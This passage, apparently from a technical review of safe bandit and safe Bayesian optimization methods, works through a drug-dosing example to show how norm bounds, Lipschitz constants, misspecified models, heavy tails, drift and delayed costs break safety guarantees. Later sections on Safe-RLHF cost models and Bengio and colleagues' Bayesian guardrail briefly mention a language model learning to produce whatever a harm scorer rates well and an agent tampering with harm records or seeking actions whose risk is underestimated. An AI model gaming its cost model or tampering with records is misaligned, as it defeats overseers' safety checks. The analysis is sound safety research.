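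- the smooth curve, which equals 0.5x everywhere;
- the peaked curve, which is the same except between 0.3 and 0.4, where it has a triangular peak that adds 0.3 at a dose of 0.35.

Both curves fit the data perfectly. At a dose of 0.35, the smooth curve has an expected cost of 0.175, well below the threshold of 0.3, but the peaked curve has an expected cost of 0.475, which exceeds it.

The kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ) is convenient here because its norm has a simple formula. For doses between 0 and 1,

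‖f‖² = ½[ f(0)² + f(1)² ] + ½ ∫ [ f(x)²/ℓ + ℓ f′(x)² ] dx.

The norm increases with the function's size and steepness. With ℓ = 1, it is 0.54 for the smooth curve and 1.45 for the peaked one. A peak of the same height but a tenth of the width would raise the norm to about 4.3.

At 0.35, halfway between two tested doses, s_t is 0.22. If the clinic sets B = 0.54, the upper edge of the band is just under 0.3, so the clinic certifies the dose. The dose is safe if the smooth curve is true but an overdose if the peaked one is. With B = 1.45, the upper edge is 0.50 and the clinic refuses the dose. With B = 3, the clinic could raise the dose only about 0.001 above the tested dose of 0.3 before the band crossed the threshold.

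The data provide only a lower bound on the norm. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that among all functions passing through the observed points, the kernel interpolant (the noise-free version of m_t) has the smallest norm. The true function's norm must be at least as large and can be larger by any amount. For the seven tested doses, the lower bound is about 0.36, and both curves satisfy it.

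The value of B also depends on the kernel. If the clinic uses ℓ = 0.1 instead of 1, the norm of the smooth curve rises to 0.74 and that of the peaked curve falls to 0.88. B = 1 therefore excludes the peaked curve at ℓ = 1 but permits it at ℓ = 0.1, although the toxicity has not changed.

Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm, including Fourier integrals and expansions into simpler functions. They found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound, except in trivial cases. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that assuming the cost function belongs to the RKHS is usually harmless, but that assuming a known bound on its norm is "a severe limitation".

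### What happens when programmers choose the width

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of replaced the theoretical β_t with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. The safety theorem no longer applies with such a constant, because its proof requires a band that contains one fixed function at all points and in all rounds. The value 2 may look reasonable because it gives about 95% coverage for a normal variable, but that coverage is for a random function at a single point.

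Fiedler and colleagues first tested how often such a band misses the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy points and computed the band with the correct kernel and β = 2. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 bands failed to contain the function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The test was hard because the data covered only inputs from 0 to 1, but the band had to contain the function from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the band extends only to ±2, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10.

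They then ran SafeOpt itself. For each of the 100 functions, they set a safety floor slightly below the function's average, so that part of the range was unsafe. They gave the algorithm a valid Lipschitz constant, which they computed from the true function and increased by 10%. They did 10,000 runs per function, each with 20 evaluations. Where the algorithm used the theoretical width, they set δ = 0.01.

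| Width of the band | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| From theory, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| From theory, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| From theory, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

Final performance is scaled so that 0% is the safety floor and 100% is the function's maximum. The paper's discussion highlights the worst function, which had 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 with the constant width and 1,338 with the understated norm. The averages over all 100 functions are much lower, and with B = 2.5 the average is below the 1% that δ allows. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and a user has only one. If that function is the worst of the 100, the true failure rate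 with the understated norm is about 13 times the stated rate.

Overstating the norm can keep the algorithm from exploring. With B = 20, more than two thirds of the runs never left the initial safe action, because the band around it was too wide to certify any other. Even with the correct norm, 30% of runs never left it. There were no violations in a million runs, although δ would have allowed 10,000, so the theoretical band is much wider than these functions required. An engineer whose algorithm stays at the initial action has a strong incentive to reduce B until it moves, and the table shows the violations that occur when B is too small.

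A wrong kernel can also cause violations. When Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale four times too long, they reported violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, so at least one figure must be wrong. The danger is still well established. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, cites earlier safety violations from poorly chosen kernel parameters.

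*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both still assume that the user knows the bound.

### A cap on how fast the cost can change

No method can distinguish the smooth curve from the peaked one using only results at the tested doses, so any method that certifies 0.35 must rule out the peak by assumption. But some assumptions are easier to judge than others.

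Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on the Lipschitz constant alone. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), also assumes that the noise never exceeds a known size E. After giving dose x_t and observing the cost C_t, it certifies every dose x with

C_t + E + L|x − x_t| ≤ τ.

The guarantee holds because the true cost at x_t is at most C_t + E, and moving from x_t to x adds at most L|x − x_t|. If both assumptions are true, no violation can occur, so the guarantee has no failure probability. The Gaussian process is used only to choose among the certified doses, so users can adjust β_t and the kernel without affecting safety.

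In the same experiments, LoSBO had no violations, a final performance of 90.90%, and only 0.018% of runs that never started. These results show that it explores well, but they don't test the safety assumption. The algorithm received a valid L computed from the true function, and the theorem rules out violations when L and E are valid. LoSBO has no theorem about exploration, because SafeOpt's convergence proof does not carry over.

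The bound on the noise is a strong requirement. The clinic's noise does not meet it, because normal noise has no maximum. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and E = 0.2, about 2.3% of readings are too low by more than E, and there is a 37% chance of at least one such reading in 20 rounds. One such reading can lead LoSBO to certify a harmful dose, and later readings do not correct the mistake because LoSBO never removes a dose from the certified set.

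The Lipschitz constant L at least has a plain meaning, since it bounds the slope of the cost function. The smooth curve has a slope of 0.5 and the peaked curve a slope of up to 6.5, and a pharmacologist may have reasons to think that toxicity cannot rise as fast as the peaked curve does. In their 2025 summary, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. Estimating L from experiments is circular, because those experiments would already have to be safe.

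Sudden changes in cost are also most likely near the edge of the safe range. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a at every step. With a = 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to less than 0.0001 after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. If the cost is the final deviation, a valid L has to be over 100 million, and LoSBO could then hardly move beyond the actions it already knows are safe. An L estimated only from values of a below 1, where the system is stable, would be far too low.

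### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers still use the norm but try to estimate it during the run. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions from the RKHS that pass through the observed points, up to noise. It averages their norms and adds a statistical margin for the limited number of draws. The algorithm then checks a neural network's separate estimate against this value. In a demonstration with a true norm of 1, the required bound was 5.71 after 5 samples, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

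PACSBO's theorem assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. This depends on how the user generates them, especially on a limit for their coefficients, which the user must now choose instead of guessing B. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that a very complex function and few samples can make the assumption false, but argue that estimating the norm from data is still better than guessing it beforehand. In one simulation with a true norm of 2, SafeOpt with B = 0.4 took unsafe actions while PACSBO stayed safe, although its coefficient limit was also too low. They also tuned a real pendulum with 15 samples and no failure. However, their theorem covers only the estimate of the norm, not the safety of the whole algorithm.

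The 2025 paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues also proves a safety theorem. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, discards nearly 80 with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as its bound if the neural network's estimate is lower. It can also estimate separate norms for small regions around the tested actions. This allows faster exploration, since a function may be smooth in those regions and irregular elsewhere.

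The theorem assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. With the settings used in the experiments, it guarantees a probability of about 89% that a run has no violations, but allows a further chance of up to 1% that an unlucky set of random functions invalidates this guarantee. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice. But the test functions were random sums of kernels, like the ones the algorithm generates, so the assumption was close to true by design. On a real pendulum, the algorithm ran for 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

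Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a weak point. The true function is fixed and nobody can draw others from the process that produced it, so they say their method in effect imposes a prior belief about the function. If the clinic's random curves rarely have sharp peaks, the estimated norm will be too low for a toxicity curve that has them.

Wenzel and colleagues instead compute the interpolant's norm on finer and finer grids, measure how quickly it levels off, and extrapolate to the limit. For certain kernels, a theorem links the speed of convergence to the smoothness of the function. They compared their upper estimate with the exact norm in 16 cases, using up to 513 points per function. Their table lists an estimate of 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880, which contradicts their statement that the estimate was always an upper bound. The error is tiny, but it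 shows that the extrapolation does not guarantee an upper bound.

The method requires exact readings from a dense grid over the whole range, and every point on the grid has to be safe to test. Wenzel and colleagues mainly have in mind replacing an existing controller that is slow to compute with a faster approximation. Engineers can evaluate the slow version on a computer as often as they like. The method doesn't suit a problem like choosing drug doses, because a clinic that could safely test every dose would not need a safe learning algorithm.

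### Sampling whole functions instead

In the 2026 pendulum experiment, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues assume that the true function is a random draw from a distribution the user can sample, instead of using a norm. The algorithm draws many functions, adjusts them to agree with the data up to noise, and uses their highest and lowest values at each point as the edges of the band. In one example, a general formula required 21,338 functions, while a method that counts how many of the functions determine the edges required 674. The distribution can include functions with jumps, which are hard to represent with common kernels.

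In the clinic, this would make the assumption easier to inspect. A doctor can judge whether 50 sampled toxicity curves look plausible, which is impossible with a number such as B = 1.45. But even if they do, the true curve may not come from the same distribution. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

Their guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's, because it holds for each iteration separately. They allowed a 10% chance of failure per iteration. If each iteration failed independently with that probability, 88% of 20-iteration runs would contain at least one unsafe experiment. The pendulum results were far better than that, but the theorem did not guarantee them.

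All of these methods could give a patient the harmful dose of 0.35 if the peaked curve were true. The table shows what would lead each one to do so, assuming exact readings at the seven tested doses.

| Method | What the clinic has to get right | When it certifies 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, using the band alone | The kernel and the norm bound B | B is 0.56 or less |
| LoSBO | The Lipschitz constant L and the largest noise E | L is 3 or less |
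| PACSBO and its 2025 successor | How to generate random functions as complex as the true one | The estimated norm is 0.56 or less |
| Norm from finer grids (Wenzel and colleagues) | The smoothness of the function and a fine enough grid | The grid misses the peak, and the estimated norm is 0.56 or less |
| Sampled functions (Tokmak and colleagues, 2026) | The distribution of possible cost functions | No sampled curve exceeds 0.3 at that dose |

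The second row is the only one where a specialist could plausibly reject the wrong value without knowing about kernels or random functions. If the specialist knows from similar drugs that toxicity can rise by 0.3 within a dose change of 0.05, L must be at least 6. With L = 6, LoSBO can move only 0.025 above the tested dose of 0.3, so the clinic would approach 0.35 in small steps or not at all.

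## What if the cost model or the cost data are wrong?

A confidence set shrinks as data accumulate, whether or not the model behind it is right. Its size therefore does not show whether toxicity follows a curve instead of a line, whether a rare loss has yet to occur, whether costs have changed, or whether the readings measure the harm.

### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the true expected toxicity at dose x is 0.2x + 0.8x², which reaches the threshold of 0.3 at a dose of 0.5. The clinic fits a line through the origin to many doses spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, the kind of data that Safe-LUCB collects in its exploration phase. The fitted slope is

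Σ_t x_t c(x_t) / Σ_t x_t² = 0.2 + 0.8 × (¾ × 0.3) = 0.38.

Between 0 and 0.3, the line is never off by more than 0.018, which is small compared with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. But at a dose of 0.79, the line gives a cost of 0.3, while the true cost is 0.66. The table uses the same settings as before (a noise scale of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01).

| Patients at doses from 0 to 0.3 | Half-width | Largest certified dose | True expected cost |
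|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| No limit | Near 0 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

With 100 patients, the clinic stays within the threshold only because its confidence set is still wide. More data at low doses narrows the set around the wrong line.

If the clinic treated 1,000 patients at low doses and then gave each later patient the largest certified dose, the high-dose readings would raise the estimated slope, and the dose would return to 0.5 after roughly 250 overdoses. This correction works because a line through the origin can match the curve at any single dose. But with several drugs and many possible combinations, a linear model may not match the true cost at the combination the learner chooses.

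Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study this problem for rewards that lie within ε of a linear function of d features. They show how to choose a small set of test actions so that, without noise, least squares is off by at most ε(1 + √(2d)) at every action. The factor √(2d) arises because the estimate for an untested action is a weighted sum of test results, whose errors can add up instead of cancelling. For some feature sets, getting the error close to ε requires testing nearly every action. Their regret bound over T rounds contains a term of order εT√d. With ε = 0.01 and 100 features, this term is about 0.1 per round, and more data does not reduce it.

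A designer who knew ε could add such an error margin to every estimated cost. But the theorem assumes the learner can test any action, and for a single drug the most informative test is a dose of 1, whose true cost is also 1. If the clinic tests only doses up to 0.3, the possible error at dose x is ε(1 + 5x). In the example, toxicity between 0 and x stays within 0.137x² of some straight line. A clinic that knew this could use 0.137x² as ε and certify doses up to 0.49, just below the true limit. To know this, it would need to know how sharply toxicity can curve, which is close to knowing the Lipschitz constant that LoSBO requires.

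A cost model can be accurate on average and still let a bandit algorithm choose unsafe actions. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in ordinary prediction, where test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average error does not grow by the factor √d. But a bandit algorithm chooses its own cases, and if it seeks reward among the actions that look safe, it will tend to pick those whose costs the model underestimates.

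A linear model that is wrong about a single action can cause lasting losses. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any algorithm with optimal regret on perfectly linear problems has regret proportional to the number of rounds on some problem where only one action does not fit the linear model. In an experiment in *Robust Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022), linear Thompson sampling failed in this way under slight misspecification, while variants that allowed for departures from linearity had sublinear regret.

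*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) gives a more favourable result. LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, keeps its √T regret if the model's error at each action is at most proportional to how much worse that action is than the best one. The matching condition for costs would be that the model underestimates the cost of each unsafe action by less than the amount by which that cost exceeds the threshold. The clinic's line fails this condition at every dose between 0.5 and 0.79.

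The most practical remedy here is a richer model. If the clinic adds x² as a second feature, the cost is still linear in the unknown weights, and the model family includes the true cost curve. After the same 1,000 patients, the largest certified dose is about 0.37 instead of 0.64, because the curvature is hard to estimate from low doses. The clinic can then raise the dose gradually and learn about the curve as it goes. A richer model doesn't help if the true curve lies outside that family too, as it would if toxicity jumped at some dose.

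### A loss that has not happened yet

Suppose a company limits the expected cost per action to 1. Its usual action costs 2,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, so the expected cost is 2, twice the limit. After 1,000 uses, there is a 37% chance that every recorded cost is zero, in which case the sample mean and variance are also zero.

After 1,000 loss-free uses, if the company assumes a noise scale of R = 1, its 95% upper bound on the expected cost is 0.08, and it certifies the action. The noise is sub-Gaussian because the cost is bounded, but the simplest valid scale is R = 1,000. With that scale, the upper bound is 77, and the company would need about six million uses to reduce the margin to 1.

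Some noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are too common for it to be sub-Gaussian for any R. If we know only that the variance is finite, the confidence interval around a plain average has to be much wider. According to *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021), the tightest possible width is then of order 1/√(δt) after t observations, compared with √(log(1/δ)/t) for sub-Gaussian noise. Reducing δ by a factor of a thousand then multiplies the width by about 32, whereas it added only 30% in the earlier sub-Gaussian example.

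*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) shows that other estimates of the mean avoid most of the plain average's loss of precision on heavy-tailed data. One method ignores observations above a cutoff that rises with the number of rounds. Another splits the data into blocks and takes the median of the block averages. The confidence interval then shrinks at the sub-Gaussian rate if the variance is finite, and more slowly if only a lower-order moment is finite. If that moment is of order 1.5, halving the interval's width takes eight times as much data.

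These methods need a known bound u on the size of the fluctuations, and an error in u is dangerous when losses are rare. The company's true average squared cost is 4,000. With u set to this value, the first method ignores a loss of 2,000 in roughly the first 3,000 uses, but its wide margin, about 14 after 1,000 uses, compensates. If the company saw no losses at first and set u = 1, the margin after 1,000 uses would be only about 0.2, and the method would ignore every loss until about the twelve-millionth use. The company could therefore keep certifying the action after losses had occurred. The block method has a similar weakness, because one or two losses in 1,000 uses leave most blocks with an average of zero.

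Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra difficulty of heavy tails. The proof compares two actions that differ only in how often a rare, large payoff occurs. Rare, large payoffs also make the company's action hard to judge.

Later work extends these estimates to linear models, which requires care because the estimate has to be reliable in every direction. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) gives a regret bound that depends mainly on the variance and only logarithmically on the largest possible payoff. These papers deal with rewards. The sub-Gaussian assumption is still common for constraints, and Dragazis and Pacchiano keep it even though they limit the realized cost. *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints* (2022) tested its algorithms on real data with heavy tails, which its theory does not cover. Two of them violated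 the constraint in an average of 21 and 47 rounds out of 10,000. These results are encouraging, but they come from one data set and don't show how large the violations were.

Outside knowledge of how large a rare loss can be helps most. If the company knows that every cost is either 0 or 2,000, then after 1,000 uses without a loss it can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the loss rate is below 0.3% and the expected cost is below 6. It would need about 6,000 uses without a loss to lower the bound on the expected cost to 1.

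### Old data after a change

Suppose the clinic has treated 1,000 patients at doses near 0.6 when a new batch of the drug raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.8. The largest safe dose falls to 0.375. The next patient still receives about 0.6, with an expected cost of 0.48. After another 1,000 patients, the fitted slope has risen only to 0.63, because half of the data are out of date. The dose is about 0.48 and its expected cost is 0.38, still above the threshold. (These figures leave out the small margin for uncertainty.)

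Algorithms for changing rewards limit the influence of old data by restarting at intervals, using only a recent window, or giving older data less weight. If the clinic used data from only its last 100 patients, it would recover much sooner, but its confidence set would never become narrow, so it could certify doses only up to about 0.51 even if nothing ever changed. It would also still overdose the first patients after a sudden change.

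*Interference Constrained Beam Alignment for Time-Varying Channels via Kernelized Bandits* (2022) shows that restarting also works with a changing constraint, but it treats the constraint as soft, which allows violations. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) studies decisions that also affect the learner's later situation. It notes that keeping violations small may be impossible without knowing how the problem will change, and it guarantees safety only in the long run.

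Stronger guarantees require a known limit on the speed of change. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, which adapts SafeOpt to use such a limit. At each step, TVSafeOpt widens the old confidence intervals by the largest possible change, combines them with new data, and requires a further margin for the next step. If expected toxicity can change by at most 0.001 per patient, a dose whose expected toxicity was at most 0.2 a hundred patients ago may have an expected toxicity of 0.3 today. The set of certified actions can therefore shrink, and the algorithm stops if it becomes empty. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified action is safe at every step, provided the limits on change and the other assumptions, including a bound on the RKHS norm, are correct.

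In an artificial test by Li and colleagues, the starting action became unsafe over time. SafeOpt still classified it as safe, while TVSafeOpt accounted for the possibility that it was not. In a study of three gas compressors based on real operating data, TVSafeOpt's certified sets had 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's. They also covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's total regret was 74.9% higher. TVSafeOpt's sets still contained some unsafe settings, although the abstract says the study confirms the algorithm's safety. The paper also offers a version without explicit limits on change, because such limits are hard to estimate in practice.

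A simpler rule gives a guarantee with no failure probability, but it needs much more information. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, assume that the learner sees the whole constraint function after each choice, and that its value at any action changes by at most h per round. The learner picks the best action that satisfied the last constraint with at least h to spare, which is still safe because its cost can rise by at most h. If h does not shrink as the run gets longer, their regret bound grows in proportion to T. The clinic could not apply this rule because each patient gives it only one noisy reading at one dose.

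All of these methods depend on slow or predictable change. Hamoud and colleagues say a large, abrupt change may make safety impossible to guarantee, and a new batch of a drug can cause such a change. The clinic could test each batch before using it, or return to a low dose whenever something known to affect toxicity changes. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) warns that its method could cause harm if constraints vary over time, and recommends monitoring many measures of performance.

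### Delayed and missing costs

Suppose toxicity takes 30 days to develop fully and the clinic treats 10 patients a day, so it treats 300 patients before it gets its first complete reading. If it uses only complete readings, the delay reduces the benefit somewhat but does not make the confidence set wrong. But if it scores each patient after one day, when half of the toxicity has appeared, it estimates a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.5 and will approve even the full dose of 1, whose true expected cost is 0.5.

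Missing readings only slow learning if they are missing at random, but they cause bias when the outcome affects who reports it. Suppose a treatment causes a toxic reaction in 20% of patients, the limit is 15%, and half of those who react never return to the clinic. Out of 100 patients, 90 return and 10 of them report a reaction, a rate of 11%, which is below the limit. Treating more patients would make the clinic more certain of this rate without correcting it.

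One safe remedy is to count each missing patient as a reaction. This gives 20 reactions out of 100, so the clinic rejects the treatment. The method becomes very cautious when many healthy patients also fail to return, so following up a random sample of the missing patients would usually be better.

Some bandit models allow for costs that the learner does not observe. Hutchinson and colleagues cite one in which different limits apply to different groups of actions, and the learner observes the cost for a limit only when it picks an action from that limit's group. In that model, the learner's choice of action determines which costs are missing, so the missing data do not hide an action's worst outcomes.

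### A cost model trained on comparisons

When nobody can measure the harm directly, the learner can use a proxy. In language model training, for example, the prompt is the context, the response is the action, and a second model may supply the cost by scoring how harmful the response is. Errors in these scores have the same effect as a faulty toxicity test, but they can be systematic, and the language model learns to produce whatever scores well.

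Safe-RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) trains its cost model on human judgements. People compare two responses, say which is more harmful, and label each as safe or unsafe. The method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people judge response A more harmful than response B is σ(C_A − C_B), where C_A and C_B are the responses' cost scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A positive score means the response is unsafe.

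Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. In their toy example, two kinds of response are both labelled safe, but people always judge the second to be more harmful. The first has a fixed score of −0.9. With K responses there are K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, and the second score C minimizes

−(K(K − 1)/2) log σ(C + 0.9) − K log σ(−C).

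The first term is lower when the gap between the two scores is large, and the second is lower when C is negative. With five responses, the minimum is at about C = 0.1, so the cost model classifies a response labeled safe as unsafe.

The example depends on holding the first score at −0.9. If that score were −5, the best value of C would be about −2.1, which satisfies both the ranking and the label. A cost model that can lower the first score therefore does not necessarily make this mistake. The example shows how the two kinds of data can conflict when the scores can change only by a limited amount, but it does not prove that every such model misclassifies safe responses.

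Pandit and colleagues trained their replacement cost model using only labels that people gave to responses to 2,500 prompts, marking each response as safe or unsafe. To compare the two cost models, they generated responses to 1,000 prompts with each of two language models and had human experts check the responses that a cost model classified as safe.

| Responses from | Cost model | Called safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
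|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | Safe-RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe-RLHF | New | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| New language model | Safe-RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| New language model | New | 898 | 842 | 56 |

The older cost model's errors were mostly false alarms. In the first pair of rows, it rejected at least 628 responses that experts considered safe. One likely reason is that its scores depend on particular words, since it also gave an unsafe score to a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Its safe ratings were correct about as often as the new model's, 91.5% of the time compared with 90.8%.

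The new model is much more useful, but the table does not show that it is better at catching unsafe responses. It approved 72 of them, while the old model approved 8. The paper says that its method is about eight times more efficient at identifying unsafe responses, but that figure is the ratio of 786 to 94, the numbers of responses that the new and old models called safe.

Human judges also compared the language models' responses to 1,172 prompts, and the new language model had a win rate of 59% against Safe-RLHF for harmlessness. On 120 prompts designed to bypass safety training, it gave 106 safe responses and Safe-RLHF gave 22. However, the new cost model scored these responses, and the new language model had been trained on scores from the same cost model.

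The word "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem about the training objective. If the penalty for breaking the limit is large enough, the best policy exceeds the limit on expected cost by at most a chosen amount. The theorem bounds cost only as the cost model scores it, so even a perfect optimizer would have let through the 56 unsafe responses in the last row, about 6% of those that the cost model approved. Developers need human checks of the responses that the trained model produces, repeated as training changes them, because an error rate measured on earlier responses may no longer apply.

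### Keeping several models of harm

When nobody knows which model is right, a learner can keep several and act on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea to bound the probability of harm from each action. Each model, or hypothesis, predicts the data and gives a probability of harm. The learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight and updates it to a posterior weight as data arrive.

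The learner then lists the hypotheses from the highest posterior weight to the lowest. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight down to that point in the list. If P* is the prior weight of the true hypothesis and α < δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any kept hypothesis

for every action in every round.

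The proof uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, which is never negative and does not increase on average over time. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always keeps a weight of at least δP*. This is more than α, and the weights add up to 1, so the true hypothesis stays among those kept. As with the linear confidence sets, the bound holds even though the learner chooses its actions based on earlier results.

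Suppose expected toxicity in the clinic is the probability of a toxic reaction, and the clinic gives equal prior weight to the line 0.38x and the curve 0.2x + 0.8x². With δ = 0.05, any α below 0.025 is small enough. If the curve is true, then with probability at least 95% the clinic keeps the curve in every round. The clinic refuses the dose of 0.79 as long as it keeps the curve.

If the clinic had considered only straight lines, the curve would have had a prior weight of zero and the theorem would not apply. The data would favour the line that best fits the low doses, and the clinic would approve harmful doses as before. The method protects against choosing the wrong hypothesis from a list only if the list includes the right one. P* is also unknown in practice, so the user cannot check the condition on α without a lower limit on the prior weight of the truth.

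Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on an artificial bandit problem with ten actions and up to 25 rounds. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the expected rewards, so there were 1,024 hypotheses, all with equal prior weight. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the run ended. A guardrail blocked every action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was too high.

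Over 10,000 runs, the guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At large values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all hypotheses. For δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In this experiment, the settings with a meaningful guarantee were too cautious to be of much use.

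A second theorem needs no α. If the data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the learner can eventually use the single hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. The theorem does not give the number of data points this takes, and a learner that changes its actions as it learns does not produce such data. Calculating the posterior weights is also a problem for realistic systems. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks, but leave open how to correct for the networks' errors and how to stop an agent from finding actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

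The method can include the possibility of a faulty signal as a separate hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two fit the data equally well, however much data the learner collects. If α is small enough, the learner very probably keeps both until the recording first fails. If the first hypothesis also counts tampering with the records as harm, the learner can refuse actions that would cause the first failure. After a failure, the second hypothesis fits the data better, because the learner sees only the records.

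## Why can an action with an acceptable expected cost still do harm?

Suppose the cost model is right, the readings are accurate and the guarantee holds in every round. The clinic never gives a dose above 0.6, but each patient's toxicity still depends on the noise.

### A good learner ends up at the limit

In many problems, the best permitted action has an expected cost exactly at the limit τ. If reward and cost both rise with the dose, as they do in the clinic, the learner can improve on any dose with an expected cost below τ by raising it slightly. The best permitted action also has an expected cost of τ whenever reward and cost are linear and the action set is convex, unless the best action overall already satisfies the constraint.

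When an action's expected cost equals the limit τ, as with the clinic's dose of 0.6, symmetric noise pushes the realized cost above τ about half the time. An algorithm with low regret reaches such actions sooner, so its patients' costs exceed τ more often than those under a slower algorithm with the same guarantee.

If the noise is skewed, a smaller share of patients can exceed the threshold but suffer worse harm. For example, a dose might cause a toxicity of 0.2 in 90% of patients and 1.2 in the other 10%. Its expected cost is 0.3, which equals the threshold, so the dose is permitted. But one patient in ten has a toxicity four times the threshold.

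### Two treatments with the same expected cost

Keeping an action's expected cost below the limit helps only if the noise is small compared with the gap between them. If two treatments both have an expected toxicity of 0.25, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the second is more likely to exceed any limit above 0.25.

| Standard deviation | Patients above 0.3 | Average toxicity of those patients |
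|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.68 |

A constraint on expected cost treats the two treatments as equally safe. It would even permit the second while forbidding a steadier treatment with a mean toxicity of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Yet 31% of patients on the permitted treatment would have a toxicity above 0.5, compared with practically none on the forbidden one.

The sub-Gaussian assumption does not distinguish the treatments either. The standard algorithms use one noise scale R for all actions, and R = 0.5 is valid for both treatments. A larger R widens the confidence sets, so the learner needs more data before it certifies an action, but with enough data it still certifies both treatments.

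### A limit on the realized cost

When the size of the noise depends on the action or the context, statisticians call it heteroscedastic. Dragazis and Pacchiano designed their algorithm for one such case, in which a higher dose raises both the average cost and the noise. They model the cost as

C_t = g(x_t) ( ⟨z_t, μ*⟩ + ξ_t ),

where x_t is a dose between 0 and 1 and z_t is the patient's context. The function g is a known dose-response curve that rises from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at dose 1. The reward has the same form, with its own weights and noise. At half the full response, both the expected cost and the standard deviation are half as large.

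The learner must keep the probability that C_t exceeds τ at or below p in each round. If it knew the distribution of the noise, it could use the exact quantile. Dragazis and Pacchiano assume only sub-Gaussian noise of scale R, for which the probability that ξ_t is at least s is at most exp(−s²/(2R²)). Setting this bound equal to p gives s = R√(2 log(1/p)). It is therefore enough that

g(x_t) ( ⟨z_t, μ*⟩ + R√(2 log(1/p)) ) ≤ τ.

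This condition is their Lemma 1. (The paper writes δ for the tail probability and δ′ for the failure probability of the confidence sets.)

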